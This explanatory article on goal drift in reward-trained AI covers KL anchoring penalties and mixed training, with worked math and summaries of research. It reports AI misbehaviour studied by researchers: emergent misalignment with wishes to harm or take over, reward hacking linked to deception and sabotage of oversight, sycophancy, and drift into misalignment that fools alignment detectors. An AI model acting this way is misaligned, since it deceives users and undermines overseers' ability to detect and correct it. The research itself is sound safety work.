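# Keeping a reward-trained agent on its intended goal with anchoring penalties and mixed training signals

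## How reward training can move an agent away from its intended goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers use it for game-playing programs, robots and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The score only approximates what the designers want, so training can lead to goal drift, in which an agent comes close to the intended behaviour and then moves away from it as training continues and the score keeps rising.

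Researchers have focused mostly on two defences against goal drift. An anchoring term penalises the agent during training for departing from an earlier version of itself that its designers trust. Mixed training combines the task the agent is learning with examples of the behaviour worth keeping, or with a second reward for that behaviour. Most evidence on both defences comes from language models, so the background below is mainly about these models.

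### Policies, rewards and updates

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature and turns a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts with a random policy that makes the temperature swing wildly, and might then learn one such as "heater on below 70, off above."

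In a language model, the policy is the neural network. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model writes by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. The reward usually comes once, for the whole answer. Unlike the thermostat, a language model already has a lot of ability and good behaviour when reinforcement learning starts, and the training can damage these as well as improve them.

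Most of this training uses policy-gradient methods, and a single update goes roughly like this. The model writes several answers to one prompt. A scorer gives each answer a number. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each, which leaves a quantity called the advantage, and then shifts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) a small step, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. In symbols:

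Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and A is the advantage. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is one half, so the update pushes the probabilities of the first two up and those of the last two down with equal strength. Training repeats this update thousands of times.

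The score doesn't show why an answer was rated highly. If the two winning answers were correct and also flattered the user, the update makes both correctness and flattery more probable. Only later comparisons can separate the two, provided that the scorer can distinguish them.

### The order of training

Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a language model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model continues text instead of answering questions, so a prompt asking for the capital of France may well lead it to produce another question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In the next stage, preference tuning, people compare pairs of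 the model's answers. Often a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model using its scores. In the last stage, a program determines the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether software tests pass.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate fixed text written by a person or another model, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself and only the score comes from outside.

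Training recipes have grown longer and less uniform. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe was standard when ChatGPT appeared, used about 10,000 demonstrations, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, by Lambert's account. Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs before a short stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The order of stages also varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports training the largest one by reinforcement learning in five separate domains, merging the five resulting networks, and only then finishing with supervised fine-tuning. In all these recipes, each stage starts from the network the previous stage produced, so good behaviour learned at one stage has to survive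 the next, whatever that stage rewards.

### Why the reward is not the goal

The intended goal is the behaviour the designers want. The proxy reward is the score that training actually uses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r\*(x, y) for how good answer y to prompt x really is and r̃(x, y) for its proxy reward, and defines the proxy gap as r\* − r̃. Nobody can compute r\* directly, so experimenters substitute a true reward, a better or independent measure that they keep out of training and use only to judge the result. Some papers call this the gold reward.

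Each kind of scorer can reward the wrong thing in a different way. A reward model reduces many people's context-dependent judgments to a single number, so a weak answer can score high for an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, which raters often liked. Using an AI model as judge is cheaper, but the policy then learns to satisfy that model's approximation of human values, including its errors. A program can check answers that are clearly right or wrong, such as sums, but it usually checks only the end result, so it gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

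Early in training these gaps may hardly matter, because high-scoring answers also tend to be good. Continued optimization pushes the policy toward unusual outputs that the scorer's training data barely covered, where the score stops tracking quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old, but that reward doesn't fully measure the intended goal.

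### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To keep a policy near an earlier one, engineers need a number for the distance between them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

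Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, honestly or with flattery. Before reinforcement learning, the model, Q, is honest with probability 0.9 and flatters with probability 0.1. Afterwards, the model, P, does each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. If Q had flattered with probability 0.01, the same P would give 1.61 nats, because the divergence grows steeply when P often does what Q almost never did.

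KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q in the first example gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. It also doesn't measure whether a change was an improvement. If the labels "honest" and "flattering" were exchanged in the example, so that training made the model more honest, the result would still be 0.51.

Real answers are hundreds of tokens long, so there are too many possible answers to sum over. Instead, the algorithm samples answers from the policy being trained and averages ln P − ln Q over them, where P is an answer's probability under that policy and Q is its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty, the most common anchoring term, subtracts a multiple of this average from the reward.

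### Never learning the goal, losing it, and wandering from it mid-task

An agent may pursue the wrong goal because it never learned the intended one, rather than because it drifted away from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gives the standard demonstration, using an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. During training the coin was always at the far right end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

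The researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, a term they adopted from Rohin Shah of DeepMind. It means that the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, so no update could favour one over the other, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. A follow-up test supports this explanation. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent kept running through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

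The reward in CoinRun was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following despite repeated penalties. A misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward that trained it, which distinguishes this failure from exploiting a faulty reward, where the agent scores well. The survey of reward hacking lists goal misgeneralization among the closely related names for its subject, but the two are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Keeping the CoinRun agent close to an earlier version of itself would only preserve its habit of running right. Changing the training data helped, and the agent went for the coin far more often when the coin was placed randomly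 in just 2% of training levels.

In training, goal drift occurs when a policy already behaves roughly as intended and further training moves it away from that behaviour. A public example came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model already in wide use, made it extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" got the reply "That's incredibly powerful." Lambert explains that preference data can strengthen such habits in general if it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate, but does not trace the April update to this mechanism. In this case, an earlier version with the better behaviour existed, so training could have been anchored to it.

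A model can also drift from its instructions during a long task, while its weights stay fixed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in their opening instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent held to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though every agent drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models in a simulated stock-trading job and found almost no drift under the original pressure. But many of the same models drifted when they took over a transcript in which a weaker model had already done so. This is a different use of the term "goal drift", since it involves no training and the next task starts from the same weights. Anchoring terms and mixed training work during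 training, so they could affect this kind of drift only indirectly, through the model that training produces.

### Emergent misalignment

Several experiments on the two defences need a reliable way to make a well-behaved model misbehave, and many use emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the model, which had already been through safety training, then gave misaligned answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

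*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not produce the effect in control experiments, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the flaws alone can explain it. Weaker refusals alone do not explain it either. A model with weakened safety training complies with harmful requests it would once have declined, whereas an emergently misaligned model produces harmful output without being asked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) builds its tests around this difference.

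How common the effect is depends on the questions and the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They replicated the effect on GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned than copies trained on secure code. A small model used to test a defence may therefore have shown little misalignment even without the defence.

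Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Schreiber and Goldstein lean toward the view that narrow training erodes earlier alignment, partly because alignment dropped more in models that started out better aligned. They concede that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

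Most experiments with emergent misalignment use supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad text. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. The OpenAI team produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers, and the misalignment grew as training went on. Models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than safety-trained ones, a difference that had not appeared under supervised fine-tuning. The team suspects that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training text. The team also studied a model that had learned to exploit the reward on real coding tasks, which is closer to how goal drift would arise by accident. That model showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

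## Reaching a goal and remaining in it

In control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems that change over time, reaching a target and staying there are different problems. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define both formally. Let xₖ be the state of the system at time step k, and G the set of goal states. A controller reaches the goal if

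min over k of distance(xₖ, G) = 0,

so one moment inside G is enough. It stabilises to the goal if

lim sup as k → ∞ of distance(xₖ, G) = 0,

which means that the largest distance still to come shrinks to zero as time goes on. A system that enters G and then leaves for good satisfies the reach condition but not the stabilise condition.

So and Fan's example is the double integrator, an object on a straight track whose controller sets only its acceleration, here between −1 and 1. The goal is position 1, at any velocity. An object starting at rest from position 0 reaches the goal soonest by accelerating as hard as it can the whole way, which takes about 1.4 units of time and gets it there at a speed of about 1.4. To stop at the goal, it has to accelerate for half the distance and brake for the other half, which takes 2 units. So and Fan show that a controller that minimises the time of first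 arrival reaches the goal sooner than one trained to stabilise, but then keeps swinging back and forth through it, while the stabilising controller stays there.

The two objectives give similar results if every goal state is an equilibrium, a state in which the system can rest. For example, position 1 is an equilibrium at zero speed but not at a speed of 1.4.

The difference between reaching a goal and remaining in it can be large. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated an air taxi flying to a drop-off point and a tractor pulling up beside a moving harvester. Controllers trained only to reach the target safely did so in 98.9% of runs with the taxi and 100% with the tractor, but they reached it and stayed in 0% of runs with the taxi and 73.5% with the tractor. In one failed run, the tractor did not begin to slow down until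 it was in the middle of the target zone. Chenevert and colleagues then identified the states inside the zone from which a vehicle could remain there despite disturbances such as wind. They trained one controller to reach those states and another to take over and stay in the zone. Success rose to 93.0% with the taxi and 99.3% with the tractor.

### From vehicles to policies in training

The same distinction applies to training, with the policy in place of the vehicle. The state is the network's weights, and the goal set contains all the weights that produce the intended behaviour. A point in this set is an equilibrium only if the average update there is zero. A model that passes every alignment test halfway through training has reached the goal set, but later updates may still move it out.

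Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial environments, such as grids, where they could compute every reward exactly. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then calculated the policy each proxy would produce under increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell as the pressure grew. That share depends on how they sampled the environments and proxies, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in real systems.

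Their explanation is geometric. Suppose we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward increases steadily in one direction across it. If the directions of the true and proxy rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving toward more proxy reward almost always raises the true reward too, at first. But the path eventually meets a face of the solid and has to turn along it. The new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy reward, so training continues past the point where the true reward was highest.

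### A policy with one number

A small example shows what each defence can do about this. Suppose the policy is one number, x. The intended goal is x = 0, and training starts there. Training reduces a proxy loss of ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. The slope of this loss is x − 1, which is −1 at the starting point, so the first update moves the policy off the goal. With a learning rate of 0.1, x goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and approaches 1. If training had started at −1, x would have passed through the goal between the sixth and seventh updates and carried on toward 1, like the object on the track.

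Now add an anchor of strength k, which penalises distance from the starting point by (k/2)x². Training settles where the two slopes cancel out:

(x − 1) + kx = 0, so x = 1/(1 + k).

With k = 1 the policy settles at 0.5, and with k = 9 at 0.1. No finite k brings it to 0. The anchor therefore limits the drift but doesn't make the goal a resting point. If the designers later remove the anchor, the slope at 0.1 is −0.9, and x moves to 1, just as it would have without the anchor. It would take experiments to find out whether a language model reverts like this when engineers remove its KL penalty.

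Mixed training adds a second signal. Alignment data is imperfect too, so suppose that this signal has its optimum at 0.3 and adds (m/2)(x − 0.3)² to the loss. The resting point becomes

x = (1 + 0.3m)/(1 + k + m).

The table gives some values and the share of the possible improvement in proxy loss that the policy has achieved by the time it settles.

| Anchor strength k | Second signal strength m | Resting point x | Share of proxy improvement |
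|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.34 | 56% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.38 | 61% |

The strong anchor keeps the policy closest to the goal but prevents most of the improvement. If the proxy partly measures something useful, such as programming skill, the policy also gains much less of it.

The example also favours the anchor because the starting point is exactly the intended goal. An anchor pulls toward the start, wherever that is. If the trusted policy had been at 0.2, an anchor of strength 9 would hold x at 0.28, and stronger anchors would bring it closer to 0.2 but never below. A second signal pulls toward its own optimum. With an optimum of 0 and a strength of 9, it would bring x to 0.1 from any starting point. With an optimum of 0.3 and no anchor, it could never bring x below 0.3. So the choice between the defences depends partly on whether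 the earlier policy or the behaviour that the alignment data rewards is closer to the intended goal.

If the task loss has its own minimum at 0, every update pushes x back toward the goal, and the policy needs no anchor. If the task loss doesn't depend on x, the policy stays at 0 only because nothing pushes it away, and nothing brings it back if it moves. Real updates are noisy because each uses a small sample of prompts. If noise moves x by about 0.01 per update in a random direction, x will typically be about 0.1 from the goal after 100 updates and about 1 after 10,000. An anchor that pulls x back by 1% of its distance at each update would keep the typical distance at about 0.07. A weak anchor therefore protects well against random drift, but much less well against a steady push from the proxy.

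A real network has billions of weights and a far more complicated loss, so these numbers can't be used to predict its behavior. But for small changes in a policy's probabilities, the KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the example reasonably illustrates a KL penalty close to the reference policy.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

It is an open question which of these cases describes an aligned AI system. *The alignment stability problem*, an essay about systems that keep learning after deployment, raises the possibility that some would stabilise themselves, because a sufficiently intelligent agent with one coherent goal would try to stop that goal from changing. The essay expresses less confidence about a system that has to balance many goals and whose understanding of them changes as it learns.

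*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) describes a more pessimistic possibility, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if those modifications select for alignment using fixed and unreliable measures. The modifications could be training updates or changes to an agent's long-term memory.

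They begin with an analogy to heat. A warm pot in a cold room is a very specific arrangement of molecules, and random motion turns it into a less specific one. Aligned behaviour is also specific, so random changes should tend to destroy it. However, they point out that the same reasoning applies to hidden misalignment. Developers correct misalignment that they can see, so a system would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a specific arrangement. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect drift from alignment to hidden misalignment rather than the reverse.

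Their candidate is a counting argument that many more goals may be compatible with looking aligned than with being aligned. This would produce drift only if three things are true. First, covertly misaligned networks that do about as well in training as aligned ones must take up a much larger region of the space of possible weights. Second, a path of low loss must connect the aligned and misaligned regions, since otherwise the updates would push the network back. Third, long training must tend to end in larger regions, regardless of where it started. In the one-number example, the connecting path corresponds to a flat stretch of the loss, where small random changes can add up. Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested these claims.

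#### Two toy models

To see how fast drift might be, they simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and its misalignment is either detectable or not. At every step, some agents become misaligned, and developers eliminate those they can detect. New aligned agents replace the eliminated ones, with drift probabilities and detectability drawn from those in the current population.

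Drift was surprisingly slow. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 20 to 40. This happens because elimination removes fast-drifting agents first, and most of the agents left after 20 steps take longer than 20 steps to drift. But the result depended heavily on the starting population. When few agents had drift probabilities near zero, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the slowdown.

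In the model, an undetectably misaligned agent can never become aligned again or be caught. This assumption largely determines the direction of the result, so the simulation is more informative about how fast drift occurs than about whether it occurs. Eicher (2026) studied a related evolutionary model in which repeated alignment tests select among beliefs. In that model, deceptive beliefs could take over a population even when the correlation between a belief's test score and its true value was 0.8.

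Clymer and colleagues' other toy model uses gradient descent instead of selection. Its four variables are the trained model's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures alignment. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading, and occasionally lowers alignment slightly.

Without noise, the reading is alignment plus bias, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0, and nudges lower alignment to 0.9. The reading falls to 0.9, and training brings it back to 1 by raising alignment and bias by 0.05 each, since both contribute equally to the reading. Alignment is now 0.95 and bias is 0.05. After another round of the same size, alignment is 0.90 and bias is 0.10. At this rate alignment would reach zero after 20 rounds, even though the reading returns to 1 after each round. Noise alone also makes the detector less reliable, because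 every false alarm pushes the bias up even if the model is perfectly aligned.

When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty on the detector's bias, this drift no longer took alignment to zero. They intended the penalty to represent the capability a network would lose by evading detection. For instance, a change that fools a lie detector might also damage something the network needs for writing code. The penalty anchors the detector, and a large enough one kept the model aligned. The outcome in this model therefore depends on the size of the loss of capability, which nobody has measured for the kind of system the researchers have in mind.

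#### Mixed results and the authors' doubts

Clymer and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on real language models. They started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that rarely broke the law to gain power in their tests. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewards nor discourages such behaviour. The tests made the model choose between protecting its own freedom to operate and acting legally or honestly. In one, it could give legislators an accurate assessment of mandatory off-switches for AI, or exaggerate the dangers to scare them away from the idea.

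The Llama model drifted very little. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, became more misaligned and then less so as fine-tuning went on. Neither result fits the first half of Clymer and colleagues' hypothesis, that alignment decays without selection for it, and they could not explain why the models differed. The experiment did not test the second half, that selection with an imperfect detector eventually fails.

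They cite other evidence on both sides. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and Cundy and colleagues found that training a model against a lie detector makes the detector less effective. On the other hand, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without any reward for honesty or harmlessness, mostly produced benign reasoning. The misalignment they had seen in language models also mostly resembled characters from the pretraining text or behaviour that reinforcement learning had directly rewarded, and did not look like the result of models arriving at new goals at random.

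Overall, they guessed that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice. The misaligned region may not be larger, or a ridge of higher loss may separate it from the aligned one. Even if drift occurs, developers may stay ahead of it by removing fast-drifting systems and improving their detectors. They were judging the models of late 2025, and thought the hypothesis might describe more powerful systems better. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a later post on the same blog, treats drift after training as a greater concern. It argues that an AI that starts with largely benign motivations could develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment, and calls this the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI.

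A commenter on the original post distinguishes drift from the unsurprising result of training on something other than alignment, and puts bad goals produced by reinforcement learning on task completion in the second category. In the one-number example, drift corresponds to noise on a flat loss, and the second category to a steady slope toward 1. Goal drift as defined here includes both, so even strong evidence against the Alignment Drift Hypothesis would not show that good behaviour survives a reward that pushes against it.

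### Maze agents trained on two goals in sequence

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides more direct evidence on what happens to a goal during further reward training. Brown and Young trained small image-reading networks to find an object in mazes on an 8 by 8 grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible objects combined three colours with four shapes.

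The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve learned to find just one object. The other 96 were copies of these, trained for another 3 million steps with a goal chosen from eight objects, sometimes the same one as before. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They used these choices to calculate a score for each object, like a chess rating. In about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation, the scores predicted which object an agent chose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even in situations they had not seen in training.

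Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also learned to value crosses. The training used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and the listed settings include no anchor to the first-stage policy. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from the one just before it, but the policy can still move any distance over many updates.

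When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain both findings with a model of the agent's values. In its simplest version, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until they add up to some fixed amount, say 2. Training on the blue diamond brings blue and diamond to 1 each. Training on the red cross then brings red and cross to 1 each and leaves blue and diamond unchanged. If the first object is a red diamond, however, the red cross already has a value of 1 before training on it begins. Training adds another 1, split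 equally between red and cross, which leaves red at 1.5 and cross at 0.5. Reversing the order of the goals would leave diamond at 0.5 and cross at 1.

The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and for confusion between features. It predicted which object an agent would prefer in about 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the latest training stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87%, so what an agent had trained on mattered far more than the order.

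This persistence corresponds to the flat loss in the one-number example. The second-stage mazes in the main analysis contained only the new goal, so an agent never lost reward by also liking blue diamonds, and training put little pressure on that preference. Brown and Young trained a further 190 agents with distractors, which are objects that earn nothing when reached. In their equations for this case, training raises the value of the goal's features and lowers the value of the distractor's. If the old goal were a distractor in the new mazes, the model would predict that the agent comes to value it less. The 108 agents therefore show only that a goal can survive later training that doesn't penalise it.

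The agents came to value colours and shapes in general, not just the object that had earned the reward. If an agent's first goal misgeneralized, that mistake could also persist. The experiments were limited to one type of network, one algorithm, at most two stages and a single random seed per agent.

Language models seem to show a similar pattern. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that models expressed through supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the values, and they persisted through preference tuning, mainly because the preferred and rejected answers in a typical pair expressed much the same values, so training on them did little to change those values. When artificial pairs differed sharply in values, preference tuning could override what the model had learned earlier. However, many preference-tuning methods include an anchoring term,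 which may account for some of the persistence.

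## The penalty for departing from a reference policy

With a KL penalty, training no longer maximises the expected proxy reward alone. It maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training, r is the proxy reward and π_ref is the reference policy. The coefficient b, which many papers write as β, is the price of one nat of divergence in units of reward.

For a single prompt x, and a policy that can take any probabilities at all, the maximum is at

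π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by exp(reward/b) and rescaled so that the total is one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference".

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a compact proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln π_ref = ln π\* − r/b + ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

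J(π) = b · ln Z(x) − b · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π\*. Training with the penalty therefore moves the policy toward π\*, a fixed target that gives nonzero probability to anything the reference policy might do.

### An exploit that starts at 1%

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A good one has reference probability 0.70 and proxy reward 1, an unhelpful one has probability 0.29 and reward 0, and an exploit that is worthless to the user has probability 0.01 and reward 5. At b = 2, the multipliers are e^0.5, 1 and e^2.5, or about 1.65, 1 and 12.2. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 1.154, 0.290 and 0.122, and dividing each product by their sum of 1.566 gives the first trained policy in the table.

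| b | Good response | Unhelpful response | Exploit | Average proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 73.7% | 18.5% | 7.8% | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 51.7% | 7.9% | 40.4% | 2.54 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 97.6% | 4.90 | 4.38 |

If the true reward is 1 for the good response and 0 for the others, its average is the share of good responses. This average rises slightly at b = 2 and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. This overoptimization occurs even though the penalty is present throughout.

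An exploit's rarity under the reference policy protects against it less than one might expect, because its odds after training grow exponentially with its reward. An exploit 100 times rarer than another response needs only 4.6b more reward to become equally likely. If the exploit in the example earned 10 instead of 5, it would reach 51% at b = 2. The penalty rules out an exploit at every b only if the reference policy never produces it, and a language model gives almost any text some small probability.

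The penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of good responses that are rare. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that under a penalty on the whole policy, even the optimal policy gives some incorrect answers, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL divergence. For example, if the reference policy solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a correct answer earns 1, the optimal policy at b = 1 solves it in only 23%.

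### Computing the penalty token by token

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The training program runs the reference model over each sampled response and adds up ln π − ln π_ref across the tokens. This sum estimates the divergence, and engineers call the estimator K1.

A popular alternative, K3, sums ρ − 1 − ln ρ over the tokens, where ρ = π_ref/π. It is never negative and usually varies less than K1. The earlier model flatters half the time, while its reference did so a tenth of the time. A flattering sample gives 1.61 under K1 and 0.81 under K3, and an honest one gives −0.59 and 0.21. Both estimators average 0.51 nats, the true divergence.

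Estimators that agree on the value can still give the wrong update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using each estimator. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, which changes how strongly training favors the sampled response, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. K1 has no effect on average when added to the loss. Its derivative is that of ln π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples because any probability that some responses gain must come from others. Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward had the correct average gradient.

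They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss, which the widely used algorithm GRPO popularised, trained stably despite its incorrect gradient, but K1 in the reward produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Two runs with the same b can therefore have quite different anchors.

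### What the direction changes

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called the reverse KL. It averages over the trained policy's responses, so it penalises the policy for giving responses that the reference would rarely give. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's responses and penalises the policy for becoming unlikely to give them.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the optimal policies under the two penalties. With the forward penalty, the objective splits into a reward term and an imitation term, as if the policy were also learning from examples generated by the reference model. The optimal policy is then b · π_ref/(λ − r), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

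The reverse penalty is better at keeping a rare exploit rare. In the three-response example at b = 2, the exploit's share is 8% under the reverse penalty and 54% under the forward penalty, which gives little weight to a response the reference uses 1% of the time, however common it becomes. The forward penalty is better at stopping ordinary behaviour from disappearing. At b = 0.5, it keeps 12% for the two ordinary responses, compared with 2% under the reverse penalty.

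*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematical reasoning in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's answers more varied than the task needed. The experiment measured mathematical skill and did not test alignment.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

The expectation in the objective is over the training prompts, so if those are all programming tasks, the penalty measures only how the policy has changed on programming tasks. The same weights also produce its answers to personal questions, and those can change without adding anything to the measured divergence. Even if the training data includes personal questions, changes on them can have little effect on the average. If they make up 1% of the data and the policy diverges by 0.5 nats on them, the average rises by only 0.005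 nats.

Divergence on the training prompts still carries some information about other tasks. Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that forgetting of earlier tasks closely followed the divergence on the new task's data, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). But forgetting skills is different from changing goals, since a model can keep all its skills and still learn to misuse them.

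The reference policy may also be unreliable on some inputs. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies were neural networks fitted to expert demonstrations. Away from the demonstrations, the networks' predicted variance shrank when it should have grown. For bell-shaped action distributions, the KL divergence includes the squared difference between the two average actions, divided by twice the reference's variance. If the averages differ by 1, this term is 50 when the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, and 5,000 when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore pulled the robots strongly toward actions that nobody had demonstrated. The robots learned much better when the researchers replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows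 away from its data.

### When the reference only predicts a trusted person

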